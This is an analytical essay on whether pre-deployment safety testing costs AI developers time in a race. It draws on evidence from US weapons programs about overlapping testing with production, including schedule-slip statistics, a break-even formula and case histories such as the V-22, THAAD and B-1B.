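# Does testing before deployment cost a developer time in an AI race? Evidence from weapons programs

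## What is claimed when testing is said to lose a race?

An AI race is a competition in which companies or countries try to reach a given level of AI capability before the others. Much of the argument about such races concerns pre-deployment testing, in which the developer or outsiders it brings in check a system for dangerous or disabling faults before anyone uses it. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, writes in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that many safety policies at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind focus on testing models before public release. A common argument is that a developer who waits for the results will fall behind one who does not.

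Weapons builders have faced the same choice for much longer than AI developers. Since the First World War, the US military has sometimes finished testing a weapon before producing it and sometimes begun production while tests were still running. Government analysts recorded planned and actual dates, costs and many of the faults, a kind of evidence that is scarce in the debate about AI.

### The argument, premise by premise

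People who otherwise disagree about AI policy share the belief that caution slows developers down. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause in AI development, saying "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) oppose racing in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, partly because they expect it to set off "a race to the bottom on safety practices". In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in which they accepted that competitive pressure keeps any company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar argument about weapons buying when he announced an overhaul of it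 in November 2025, saying that he meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (Military Times, 2026).

Bessent and the petitioners were talking about slowing or stopping development, which is a larger matter than testing. A pause stops work by definition. Tests can run alongside other work, and how much they hold up is an open question. Spelled out, the claim about testing has five premises:

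1. Testing takes calendar time.
2. That time delays deployment.
3. A rival who skips the tests gains the time.
4. The gain is large enough to decide who leads.
5. Rivals therefore come under pressure to cut their own testing.

All five are claims of fact, and evidence from weapons programs bears on some much more than others. Nobody disputes that tests take time, although the amount varies. Whether that time delays deployment depends on what else the deployment is waiting for. A month of flight tests does not delay an aircraft program if the radar will arrive a month late anyway. Weapons records are useful because they give the dates of both tests and deliveries, so an analyst can examine which one held up the other.

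A rival who skips the tests keeps the time saved only if the untested system works. A fault that tests would have caught early tends to surface later, when there are more units to repair. Glass (1988), in *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, warned that the resulting disruption could make a hurried program take longer than an unhurried one. The time saved must therefore exceed the expected time lost to rework, meaning the repair of faults, including faults in units already in use. The break-even condition is the point at which the two are equal. The history of weapons programs is most useful for judging whether skipping tests saves time overall, because the Pentagon has tried both approaches many times.

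Evidence from weapons programs can suggest how much time a developer would save by testing less, but it is much less useful for judging whether that saving decides who leads. That depends on how much sooner one developer reaches a given capability than another. Saving three weeks matters a great deal when rivals are two weeks apart and very little when they are a year apart, and the weapons evidence can't show how far apart two AI developers are. Statements about the stakes can't show this either. Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Even if he is right, it is unclear whether a few weeks of tests would let China pull ahead.

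The pressure to cut testing depends on what rivals believe about speed, whether or not they are correct. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company trims its safety testing to deploy sooner, the others match it, and all of them end up with less safety than they wanted while their relative positions stay about the same. There are signs of this among AI developers. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers say they now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety and that analysts need to establish its effects in each setting.

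Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tried to observe the behavior directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of participants played a race lasting at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback if they went on to win or tie, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The researchers predicted that players would behave differently under the 60 and 90 percent maximums, but found no significant difference. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often, but this result was exploratory and statistically significant in only one of the two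 full versions of the model.

The experimenters fixed the speed advantage of Unsafe play at half a step per round, and no player ever had to go back and repair anything. Because the rules made skipping safety work faster, the experiment can only show how people respond to that advantage, not whether it exists in practice. Mathematical models of such races often build in a similar assumption.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a defense analyst at the Center for a New American Security, argued that states which believed they were in a race might cut corners on testing and field AI systems prone to accidents. He held this view even though he denied that military AI was in an arms race. By one estimate, the United States spent about $5 billion on military AI research in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of its defense budget, which is far too little to fit the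 usual definition of an arms race.

Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors so that it can take off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, a condition in which a rotor loses lift as it sinks through its own downwash. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The case is good evidence that a hurried program will drop tests it needs, but weaker evidence about races, because the program manager attributed the hurry to a funding deadline and did not mention a foreign competitor. Scharre also observed that rushing one stage does not make the whole program fast. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, yet took 25 years to go from initial conception to first operational deployment.

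### How a US weapon gets from development to production

Major US weapons pass through a fixed series of decisions and tests. The table gives the usual order, and GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) describes it in more detail.

| Step, in order of time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Milestone B | Senior officials approve full development of the weapon |
| Developmental testing | Contractors and government laboratories check, under controlled conditions, whether the design meets its technical specification |
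| Milestone C | Officials approve low-rate production, a limited first run |
| Initial operational testing | Ordinary service members use weapons from that first run under realistic combat conditions |
| Independent report | The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges the tests and the weapon |
| Full-rate production decision | Officials approve building the weapon in quantity |

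Part of this sequence is required by law. Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, a major weapon may not go beyond low-rate production until initial operational testing is complete and Congress has the Director's report. Computer modeling or simulation alone does not count as a test, and the contractor's employees may not help conduct one except in roles they would also fill in combat. If the Pentagon puts a weapon into use before the full-rate production decision, the Director must report as soon as practicable. The law therefore requires testing before mass production, but a first unit can start using a weapon before its testing ends.

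Concurrency means starting production or fielding of a weapon before its testing is over. Pentagon regulations in the 1980s contained no standard way to measure it, so Glass devised one:

C = (end of operational testing − approval of low-rate production) ÷ (end of operational testing − start of operational testing) × 100

Glass measured concurrency as the share of operational testing time that remained when officials approved low-rate production. If testing runs for twelve months and officials approve production after four, concurrency is 67 percent. Approval on the first day makes it 100 percent, and approval on the last day makes it zero. Glass counted 66 percent or more as high and less than 33 percent as low. He would have preferred to use the share of tests still to be done, but complete records of individual tests did not exist.

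On this scale concurrency is a matter of degree, and programs rarely finish every test before production begins. *Weapon Systems* (Conahan 1990), which is Senate testimony, reported that the Pentagon had examined 34 major systems and found 6 highly concurrent and another 25 concurrent to a lesser extent. A program that follows the table above would count as fully concurrent by Glass's measure, since all of its initial operational testing comes after Milestone C. The size of the "limited" first run therefore matters a great deal. The Air Force intended to buy about 73 percent of the launch cars for a planned set of trains carrying nuclear missiles before operational testing was complete. Conahan said that this would in effect be full-rate production.

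US policy has alternated between the two approaches. In the 1960s, under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, the Pentagon awarded single fixed-price contracts for both development and production, which encouraged contractors to overlap them. Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard reviewed the results in 1969 and found program after program in trouble because "production had been started before engineering development was finished". He introduced a policy of "fly before buy", which required successful prototypes before production. By 1977 the complaint was that weapons took too long, and the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, recommended more overlap. In the mid-1980s, a presidential commission chaired by Packard recommended less. Most recently, Hegseth's November 2025 memorandum, as summarized in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), directs the department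 to reduce oversight of testing and streamline test requirements so that weapons reach the field sooner.

These swings produced programs of both kinds, but not a controlled experiment. Officials have tended to choose concurrency in wartime or when a threat looked urgent, and urgent programs may differ from ordinary ones in funding and political support as well as in test schedule.

### Two finishing dates

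Winning a race means reaching the finish line first, and weapons programs have at least two possible finish lines. The first is initial operational capability, the date on which a first unit has the training and equipment to use a new weapon. For an aircraft, this normally means that one squadron has begun operations. The second, often much later, is the date on which the weapon works reliably.

The B-1B bomber shows that a weapon can enter service without working as intended. The Pentagon decided to produce it in October 1981 to close what officials saw as a gap in US nuclear defenses, and operational testing began only three years later. By 1990, after expensive attempts to fix the electronics that were supposed to jam Soviet radars, Conahan told senators that the plane still would not do what the Air Force had expected. He warned against buying more systems that would end up "sitting on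 the runway unable to do the job".

The earlier date is much easier to study. Programs set a target date for initial operational capability and report when they reach it, so a study can calculate the schedule slip, or the delay beyond the planned date. But a military service can change its definition of initial capability partway through a program, so the program may meet its target date under a lower standard. Pentagon officials told Glass that such changes were exceptional, and he assumed that none had affected his sample.

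Dependability has no equivalent milestone. The closest is a finding by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation that a weapon is effective and suitable. "Effective" means that typical users can accomplish the mission with it in the expected conditions, and "suitable" covers matters such as reliability and safety. Members of Congress drew the same distinction in January 2026 when, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Sets Guardrails for Pentagon Acquisition Reforms*, they cautioned that delivering ineffective weapons quickly would not help the people who have to use them.

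Which date matters in an AI race depends on what each competitor wants. A company that wants early customers or publicity may gain from being first to release a model, even a faulty one. A company that wants the model to carry out its research, or a government that wants to rely on it in a war, gains little until the model works.

### Who keeps the record

Most of the evidence on weapons comes from three US bodies, and each has its own interest in the answer. The Congressional Budget Office, which published Glass's study, analyzes spending for Congress. Its mandate is to provide objective analysis, so the study makes no recommendations. The office probably has the smallest stake of the three in whether testing is slow or fast.

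The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, audits programs and usually tells the Pentagon what to change. It made 13 recommendations in its December 2025 report alone. Its position is also long-standing. Conahan, then one of its senior officials, told the Senate that the country could no longer afford to develop and produce expensive weapons at the same time without early evidence that they worked. Auditors go where they suspect trouble, so GAO's case studies are likely to contain more failures than a random sample of weapons would.

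Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to give itself and the Secretary of Defense an independent view of test results. The Director can withhold approval of test plans, while the program under test pays for most of the testing. The office has an obvious interest in people believing that testing is worth the wait. Hegseth ordered staff cuts there in May 2025, and GAO (2026) found that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of its oversight.

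Program managers, who supply many of the underlying dates and costs, lean the other way. Their superiors judge them largely on cost, schedule and performance targets. When a program runs late, they may see cutting or postponing tests as a reasonable way to catch up. GAO noted in 2015 that postponing a difficult test can also spare a program unwelcome scrutiny.

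## When would overlapping tests with deployment save time?

Whether a late-running program can catch up by postponing tests depends on four quantities:

- **S**, the time saved by not waiting for the tests
- **p**, the chance that the system has a serious fault that will surface sooner or later
- **E**, the repair time if testers find the fault before deployment
- **L**, the repair time if the fault surfaces after deployment

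A developer who waits spends S on tests and, with probability p, a further E on repairs. The expected total is S + pE. A developer who deploys at once spends nothing on waiting but expects to lose pL to later repairs. Overlapping tests with deployment therefore saves time on average when pL is smaller than S + pE, which rearranges to:

S > p × (L − E)

The formula compares when the system works, because L includes the time spent repairing it after deployment. A developer who cares only about the date of first use can ignore L, so overlap always looks faster to them.

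### A worked example

Take some invented numbers. Tests take 8 weeks, an early repair takes 3 weeks and a late one takes 20.

| Chance of a serious fault (p) | Expected weeks if the developer waits | Expected weeks if it overlaps | Result of overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 8.9 | 6.0 | Gains 2.9 weeks |
| 0.47 | 9.4 | 9.4 | Breaks even |
| 0.60 | 9.8 | 12.0 | Loses 2.2 weeks |

The break-even value of p is 8 ÷ 17, or about 0.47, but it depends heavily on how long a late repair takes. If a late repair took 11 weeks or less, overlapping would never lose time on average, even if a fault were certain to appear. If it took 43 weeks, overlapping would lose time on average whenever p was above 0.2.

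Individual outcomes vary widely around these averages. At p = 0.3, a developer who overlaps finishes 8 weeks ahead 70% of the time and 9 weeks behind 30% of the time. A rival who is already losing may accept such a gamble even at worse odds.

In engineering, Tahera, Earl and Eckert (2017) use a similar condition in *A Method for Improving Overlapping of Testing and Design*. Overlap saves time if the delay before redesign starts, plus any rework, is shorter than the test. They studied a British diesel engine maker whose staff often have to start redesigning an engine while tests of the current version are still running. One durability test runs for eight weeks. Engineers at the company said that it shows little in the first 28 days, and that starting the redesign then might mean up to 14 days of rework. That adds up to 42 days, two weeks less than waiting for the test to end. But some faults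 show up only when engineers inspect the engine at the end. If they began the redesign on day 50 and needed 14 days of rework, they would finish eight days later than if they had waited.

Tahera and colleagues also simulated a set of engine tests 10,000 times, using made-up durations. The tests took 28.9 days on average when run one after another. When they overlapped and computer models predicted some results early, they took 22.8 days with a 20 percent chance of rework and 24.1 days with a 50 percent chance. Rework in this simulation meant only repeating tests, not recalling engines from customers. Overlapping also made the finishing date harder to predict, with a standard deviation of two to three days instead of about one.

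### The case for and against concurrency

Supporters of concurrency in weapons programs mainly want to field a weapon sooner, either to meet a new threat or to use a technology before it becomes obsolete. Glass listed other advantages they see. A tight schedule discourages design changes that would add cost and delay. A shorter program goes through fewer management reviews and gives officials fewer chances to disrupt it by adjusting its budget. The contractor pays overhead for less time, and design engineers can work with production staff while both are still on the job. Glass also noted more self-interested motives. Managers may want to be around when the weapon is delivered, and contractors may want the government to commit production money early.

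Critics worry that tests will find a major fault after production has begun. The builder may then have to redesign the weapon, halt production and refit the units it has already made. Even a minor fault can require an expensive refit. A schedule that discourages unnecessary design changes may also discourage necessary ones.

Few people argue for removing all overlap. Birchler, Christle and Groo, in the Defense Acquisition University's *Defense AR Journal* (2011), called that impossible and perhaps undesirable. A shipyard, for example, could build one part of a ship while engineers finished designing an unrelated part. In their data on completed weapons programs, overlap did not predict cost growth. If anything, programs with little overlap had more cost growth than programs with a lot, but the relationship was weak. Their study did not measure time, but Glass's figures for 14 programs showed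 almost no link between overlap and delay.

The dispute has lasted partly because nobody observes S directly. Glass pointed out that when the Pentagon proposed a concurrent program to Congress, it did not submit an alternative plan without the overlap. Analysts could compare the program with its own schedule, but not with the alternative it was supposed to be faster than. Glass suggested that Congress could request a plan without overlap for the most urgent and most concurrent programs.

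### What makes a serious fault likely

New technology raises p. The National Research Council's *Industrial Methods for the Effective Development and Testing of Defense Systems* (2012) named immature technology as a primary cause of late and over-budget weapons, and blamed developers' overconfidence about how quickly they could turn an advance into a reliable component. The Navy's DDG-1000 destroyer entered full development with ten high-risk areas that all had to mature in parallel. If each had only a one-in-ten chance of serious trouble and the risks were independent, the chance of trouble in at least one would still be 65 percent. About three and a half years after full development began, and after spending $10 billion on the first two ships, the Navy got approval to end the program.

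Operational tests give a rough idea of how common serious faults are. According to the National Research Council, between 2001 and 2006 the Pentagon's test director found 15 of 28 systems (54 percent) unsuitable or suitable only with limitations, and 9 (32 percent) ineffective or significantly deficient. The break-even point in the invented example lies between those two shares. They are an imperfect guide to p, because the military fielded all 28 systems, often without correcting the faults. Some of those faults may never have delayed the program. Instead of repairing an unreliable system, the services often buy more units so that enough of them work on a given day, which costs money for as long as the system is in use.

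A developer deciding whether to overlap also has to estimate p in advance, and people running a program have reasons to be optimistic. GAO's *A More Constructive Test Approach Is Key to Better Weapon System Outcomes* (2000) reports that the F-22 fighter's test plan assumed a software error rate of 15 percent in the aircraft's electronics, although the rate had been 60 percent on the C-17 transport and 100 percent on the B-2 bomber. An error rate is not p, but a similar mistake about p would reverse the decision in the worked example. A developer who believed p was 0.15 would expect to save more than five weeks by overlapping, but would lose two weeks if p was really 0.6.

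### Why late repairs take longer

The number of units already built has a large effect on L. Suppose a redesign takes three weeks no matter when testers find the fault, and mechanics can then refit ten units a week. With 170 units in the field, the refit adds 17 weeks and L is 20, as in the example above. If p is 0.3, the developer can build about 267 units before the tests finish without expecting to lose time. If p is 0.6, the limit falls to about 133. This is one argument for a small first production run, which lets a program start early while limiting how many units it may have to refit.

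The Army ignored that limit when it bought cargo trailers in 1993. GAO found that it signed a five-year production contract for about 6,700 of them without testing the design. Later tests showed that the trailers damaged the trucks towing them and needed extensive changes. The Army accepted 740 of them anyway and issued them to units, then told the units to stop using them after numerous problems. It kept accepting the rest and put them into storage. Changing the design partway through the contract was expected to raise the price of each trailer by about half, not counting the cost of modifying the trailers and trucks.

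Late faults can also be expensive when few units exist. GAO calls the scramble to fix a serious problem found near the end of development "late-cycle churn", a term it borrowed from a company it visited. The Army planned to develop an early version of THAAD, a missile that intercepts ballistic missiles, in just under five years. Development took more than eight, and the cost rose from $2.5 billion to $4.2 billion. To meet an early fielding date, managers had cut back ground tests of components and relied on flight tests to find problems. Eight flight tests in a row then failed. Reviewers concluded that standard checks before launch could have found the software fault behind one failure, and that testing the missile's seeker on its own should have revealed the contamination behind another. The missile also lacked places to attach measuring instruments, so engineers struggled to diagnose failures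 before the next flight.

DarkStar, an unmanned spy plane, had a similar history. Its managers had two years and $106 million for the program. They saved money by not building a ground replica of the plane's hydraulic and mechanical systems, and they did not fully investigate problems from the first flight. The plane crashed on its second flight. Redesign and retesting stretched the program to four years and nine months and doubled its cost, and the Pentagon canceled it before learning whether the plane was useful.

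Neither delay can be blamed entirely on skipped tests. THAAD officials said its technology could not have matured in the time allowed, so the program would probably have run late even with thorough ground tests. GAO also chose these programs for close study, and they may be worse than average. They are better evidence of how a fault found late causes delay than of how long such delays typically last.

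Evidence from software is more mixed. Many programmers believe that a fault becomes much harder to fix the longer it stays in a system, and participants from Toshiba and IBM at one set of workshops reported that on large projects, fixes after delivery cost more than 100 times as much as early ones. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly all citations for this belief to one 1981 book and related work, and found that much of the underlying data was no longer available. They also examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that fixing a fault in a later phase did not take consistently or substantially more effort than fixing it soon after it was introduced.

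That result weakens any general rule that L is much larger than E. But all 171 projects used the same development method, and two of the researchers worked for the organization that had created and promoted it. The study also measured the effort spent on each fault, which can differ greatly from the delay the fault causes. A programmer might correct a line of code in an hour while thousands of users wait weeks for the new version.

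### Testing earlier

Besides waiting for tests or deploying without them, a developer can run tests earlier, so that it finds faults while they are easy to repair and has fewer left at the end. This lowers E and the chance that a serious fault will survive until the final tests. It can also shorten the final wait.

After Boeing's 747-400 airliner reached customers late in 1990, 300 engineers had to solve problems that tests had missed. So for its next airliner, the 777-200, Boeing linked more than 60 laboratories to run the plane's real electronics and controls through simulated flights, which added about 2,000 hours of testing. Boeing cut changes, errors and rework by more than 60 percent, according to GAO. The plane also had approval for long ocean crossings when the first customer received it, although regulators normally require about two years of airline service first. The extra tests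 therefore let airlines make full use of the plane sooner.

Intel learned a similar lesson when a flaw in its first Pentium chips forced it to replace more than a million of them, at a cost of about $500 million. The company then more than tripled its testing staff and began finding an estimated 95 percent of faults before making a physical chip. Later chips were many times more complex but took no longer to develop.

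GAO visited these companies because they had a reputation for delivering good products on time, and it relied heavily on what their staff said. Their experience shows that a company can test more without delivering later, but not how often this happens. When GAO proposed that major tests and major funding decisions fall in different budget years, Pentagon officials were skeptical. They said that testing a year before a decision would delay weapons and raise their cost. GAO replied that it had never meant to add a year, and dropped that wording.

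*A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities* (Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney, 1997) models when one task can safely start before another has finished. As Tahera and colleagues summarize it, overlap works best when the earlier task produces nearly final information early on and the later task can absorb changes easily. The diesel durability test is a poor candidate by that standard because most of the damage appears in its second half. Terwiesch and Loch, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Overlapping Development Activities*, likewise argued from statistical evidence that the benefit of overlap depends on how well an organization can resolve uncertainty early.

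### Limits of the formula

Tests miss some serious faults, but the formula assumes they find them all. If they find only a share c, waiting prevents only that share of late repairs, and overlap saves time when S is greater than c × p × (L − E). In the worked example with p at 0.6, overlapping loses 2.2 weeks if tests find every serious fault but saves 2.9 weeks if they find half. Poor tests therefore strengthen the case for overlapping, because they can take as long as good ones while preventing fewer late repairs.

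The Navy's SLAM-ER missile went through more than 6,200 tests and simulations before operational testing, in which only 5 of 11 firings succeeded. GAO found that some of the earlier flights had been too easy. Before one, the ground crew warmed the target area to help the missile's heat-sensing seeker. Managers had also left known problems from the previous version out of the test plan, despite repeated warnings from testers.

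L has no meaningful value when a fault has no practical repair. The Army bought 146 DIVAD anti-aircraft guns before tests raised doubts about whether they worked at long range, and the program ended in 1985. Earlier tests might not have saved the program, but they could have let the Army cancel it before buying so many guns.

Finally, the formula includes only the developer's time. It would count the Osprey crash of April 2000 as weeks lost and leave out the 19 people who died. Overlap can save a developer time while exposing other people to harm, and a developer who considers only its own schedule has no reason to count that harm.

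## Do weapons programs that overlap testing and production arrive sooner?

The records of real programs don't settle this question. Programs with a lot of overlap between testing and production have run about as late, relative to their plans, as programs with little. But overlap is supposed to shorten the plan, so a program with more of it could slip by the same percentage and still deliver its weapon sooner.

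### Fourteen programs from the 1970s

The most direct evidence comes from Glass, who analyzed 14 major weapons that entered full-scale development in the 1970s and later reached service. They included the Patriot missile, the M1 tank and the F/A-18 fighter. He compared each weapon's concurrency, the share of operational testing time left when officials approved production, with two other measures:

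Schedule slip = (actual date of initial operational capability − planned date) ÷ (planned date − start of full-scale development) × 100

Unit cost = (current estimate − changes due to quantity − changes due to economic assumptions) ÷ original estimate × 100

The slip formula divides a program's delay by its planned length, so a one-year delay counts for more in a three-year program than in a ten-year one. The Copperhead artillery shell, for example, was planned to take about 49 months and reached initial operational capability 41 months late, a slip of 84 percent. In the cost formula, 100 percent means the cost did not change and 200 percent means it doubled.

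| Concurrency | Programs | Average slip | Range of slip | Average unit cost | Range of unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (66% or more) | 4 | 50% | 22–84% | 288% | 141–527% |
| Medium (33% to 66%) | 5 | 71% | 1–126% | 233% | 118–389% |
| Low (under 33%) | 5 | 59% | 0–139% | 193% | 133–300% |

Schedules slipped least on average in programs with high concurrency and most in those with medium concurrency, so delay neither rose nor fell steadily with concurrency. Unit cost rose with concurrency. But programs within each group varied so widely that the averages are poor predictors of any one program's results. The UH-60 helicopter and an infrared version of the Maverick missile both had 50 percent concurrency, yet the helicopter's schedule slipped by 1 percent and the missile's by 100 percent.

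A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no such relationship. Glass reported a correlation of 0.12 between overlap and delay, and 0.38 between overlap and cost growth. The figure for delay seems to be missing a minus sign, because the numbers in his table give −0.12. Programs with more overlap therefore tended to have slightly less delay. With either sign, differences in overlap account for only about 1 percent of the variation in delay, compared with about 14 percent of the variation in cost growth.

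Fourteen programs are too few to support firm conclusions, and a single program can change the results. The plan for the CH-53 helicopter put all operational testing before production, and the program still slipped by 139 percent, more than any other. Leaving it out changes the correlation from −0.12 to 0.11 and cuts the low-concurrency group's average slip from 59 to 39 percent. Leaving out the Copperhead also lowers the high-concurrency group's average unit cost from 288 to 208 percent, which is below the medium group's.

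Glass did not publish margins of error, but his table contains the data needed to calculate them. The 95 percent interval for the correlation with concurrency runs from about −0.61 to 0.44 for slip and from about −0.19 to 0.76 for cost growth. (Glass's printed figure of 0.12 would give −0.44 to 0.61 for slip.) Both intervals include zero, but also fairly strong relationships. Concurrency averaged 79 percent in the high group and 15 percent in the low group. The data are compatible with programs at the higher level slipping by 78 percentage points less on average than programs at the lower level, or by 53 points more. Even these wide intervals assume that the 14 programs were a random sample, which they were not.

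There may never be enough programs to reliably detect a correlation as weak as 0.12, which would take more than 500. Dwyer (2020), in *Understanding Acquisition Speed for the Defense Department's Costliest and Most Complex Programs*, collected schedules for a little over 200 major US weapons programs begun since the early 1960s, and that total counts some variants and upgrades separately.

### Late against the plan, early on the calendar

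Slip measures delay against the plan, so even a precise estimate of it would not show which programs arrived sooner. Suppose a weapon could follow either a sequential plan of 100 months or a concurrent plan of 80 months. The table shows when it would arrive with different amounts of slip.

| Plan | Planned months | Slip | Actual months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 100 | 50% | 120 + 30 = 150 |
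| Concurrent | 80 | 50% | 120 |
| Concurrent | 80 | 87.5% | 150 |
| Concurrent | 80 | 100% | 160 |

If both programs slip 50 percent, the concurrent program takes 120 months and the sequential program takes 150, a difference that the percentage delays alone don't show. The concurrent program loses its advantage only if its slip reaches 87.5 percent while the sequential program's stays at 50 percent.

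Glass's table does not include planned lengths, so it cannot show which weapons took less time in total. If the concurrent programs had shorter plans, his results mildly favor overlap, because those programs did not slip by more on average. But his data cannot rule out an extra slip of 37.5 points, which would cancel the saving in this example.

The shorter plan may also be unrealistic. Planners can take 20 months off a schedule by assuming that tests will find nothing serious, without making the work any faster. The program would then take 150 months under either plan, but it would overrun the concurrent plan by more because that plan set an earlier finish date.

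Dwyer avoided part of this problem by studying total time as well as slip. The study compared each program's planned length with the average time that weapons of the same type, such as aircraft or satellites, had actually taken. Dwyer's fitted equation implies that programs with shorter plans slip slightly more but still finish much sooner. A plan that matches the average would slip by about 25 percent, and one 20 percent shorter by about 27 percent. If the average were 100 months, a 100-month plan would take about 125 months and an 80-month plan about 102.

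This doesn't show that shortening a plan makes a weapon arrive sooner, because planners may write short plans for simple weapons. Comparing weapons of the same broad type only partly corrects for this, since "aircraft" includes both a modified trainer and a new stealth fighter. The equation also explains only about 3 percent of the variation in slip. Dwyer concluded that optimistic schedules alone were unlikely to speed programs up, and that the Pentagon would probably have to build simpler weapons to get them faster.

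In *Acquisition Cycle Time*, Tate (2016), an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, found less reason to trust short plans. Across about 100 programs and parts of programs, they slipped, on average, by a greater percentage than their plans undercut the norm. If similar weapons take eight years, a six-year plan undercuts the norm by 25 percent, and a slip of one-third would bring the program back to eight years. *An Analysis of Weapon System Acquisition Schedules* (Drezner and Smith 1990), a study for the research organization RAND, found no strong association between the length of a plan and how the schedule turned out, and concluded that programs with fairly short plans can succeed in some circumstances.

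The planned length of a program is only a rough proxy for how much its testing and production overlap. A plan can be short because production starts before testing ends, because the weapon is simple, or because someone promised a date. Tate noted that officials often set the schedule from outside the program, with little regard for the work involved. The Army's Ground Combat Vehicle program, for example, had a delivery date for its first production vehicle before anyone had chosen a design concept.

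Dwyer also tested the related belief that reviews by senior Pentagon officials slow programs down. Programs begun in periods of strong central oversight reached initial operational capability about 16 months sooner than those begun when the military services had more control. Their schedules also slipped less, though the evidence for this was weaker. Dwyer suggested that central officials may have stopped the services from promoting programs with unrealistic schedules. The comparison concerns oversight in general rather than testing, and it rests on a handful of historical periods that also differed in other ways.

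### The programs that are missing

Glass classified 13 of 31 major programs as highly concurrent, but he included only four of those 13 in his analysis of 14 programs. The other nine, which include the B-1B bomber, the C-17 transport and the V-22 Osprey, were too recent or lacked complete data. His sample also excludes all weapons that never reached service, such as the canceled DIVAD gun, and any begun in the 1970s that were still unfinished in 1988.

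These omissions probably make weapons programs in general look faster than they were. As Tate explained, canceled programs would tend to have taken longer than average if they had continued, so leaving them out lowers the average time. Tate cited an Army review that found only about a quarter of the Army's development and testing money between 1995 and 2009 went to programs that delivered a usable weapon.

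Schedule statistics can also understate delays when a program is cancelled and replaced, because they time each new program from its own start. The Marine Corps had been trying to buy a long-range, high-speed amphibious troop carrier since 1995, and in 2016 it did not expect to have one before 2025. For comparing who gets a capability first, the relevant wait is the total time since the first program began.

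It is less clear whether the omissions favor concurrent programs over sequential ones. They would if overlap made cancellation more likely, because the surviving concurrent programs would be unusually successful. But a commitment to production can also prevent a troubled program from being canceled. Glass observed that the Pentagon cancels few programs once it has approved even low-rate production, so some concurrent programs may have stayed in the sample with long delays when similar sequential programs would have been canceled.

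### Why some programs overlapped in the first place

Urgency is a common reason for overlap, and it can also speed up a program in other ways. The Defense Science Board's *Report of the Acquisition Cycle Task Force* (1978) describes overlapping development and production in the early ballistic missile programs. Their managers also had backup projects for risky components, control of reserve funds and the freedom to move money around. If those missiles arrived quickly, nobody can tell from the dates alone how much of the speed came from overlap.

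Technical risk could bias the comparison in the same direction. The board recommended basing the amount of overlap on a program's risk. Managers who followed that advice would overlap the easier programs, which would probably have finished sooner anyway.

Other motives would make concurrency look worse than it is. According to Glass, managers sometimes turn to overlap to make up for past delays, so a program may be concurrent because it was already late. Actual overlap can also grow by accident when testing runs long and the production date stays fixed. Glass reduced this problem by using planned overlap. With only 14 cases, he could not also separate the effects of funding, urgency and technical difficulty.

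### Other searches for a pattern

Glass thought his results were consistent with the Defense Science Board's earlier review. By his account, the board studied 62 programs from 1940 to 1977 and found no correlation between concurrency and meeting goals for cost, schedule and performance. The review is weaker evidence than Glass's own study, though it appears to be much larger.

The board's task force reported finding no clear correlation between concurrency and poor quality in the finished weapon, and no convincing evidence that concurrency necessarily harmed cost, performance or usefulness in the field. It published no correlation coefficients and based these conclusions partly on discussions with experienced people. Its list of systems includes several Boeing airliners and adds up to 62 only if aircraft listed twice, such as the F-15 and F-16, are counted twice. Some of the weapons, including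 the F-18 fighter, had not yet entered service, so nobody knew how late they would be.

Many of the people who gathered the data had a stake in the conclusion, because contractors benefit from early production money. Employees of Boeing, Lockheed, Hughes, Martin Marietta and TRW led most of the panels that prepared the case histories, and a TRW executive chaired the task force. The board's review therefore cannot count as independent confirmation of Glass's result, though the board may still be right.

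The task force did collect some evidence about total time. In the 1950s and 1960s, the Pentagon generally approved production of an aircraft before its first flight. In the 1970s, approval increasingly came afterward. Full-scale development did not get noticeably longer over those decades, and the time from contract to first flight stayed at about two years. But the production and deployment phase lengthened considerably. The task force blamed operational testing, reduced concurrency and a shortage of money to buy the weapons on the original schedule.

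This is the best support in the report for the idea that overlap saves time, and the mechanism is plausible. If production waits for development to end, a factory may stand idle, and the contractor then loses time restarting the line and requalifying its processes. But all three suspected causes were present in the same years, and the task force did not estimate how much delay each one caused. A lack of money could have lengthened production even if every program had kept its earlier overlap.

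The task force favored limited overlap between testing and production. A program would first build the weapon at a low rate and test whether it was suitable for field use before officials approved production at a high rate. The task force therefore disagreed with critics of concurrency partly about how much a program should build before the test results came in.

More than three decades later, Birchler, Christle and Groo wrote for the Defense Acquisition University that the literature on concurrency was "surprisingly thin". They found only two earlier studies of how concurrency relates to cost growth, one of them Glass's, and both reported a very weak correlation. Their own study measured overlap by funding instead of test dates, as the share of a program's development money that fell in years when it also received production money. They ignored the last 5 percent of development money because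 small upgrades can continue for decades.

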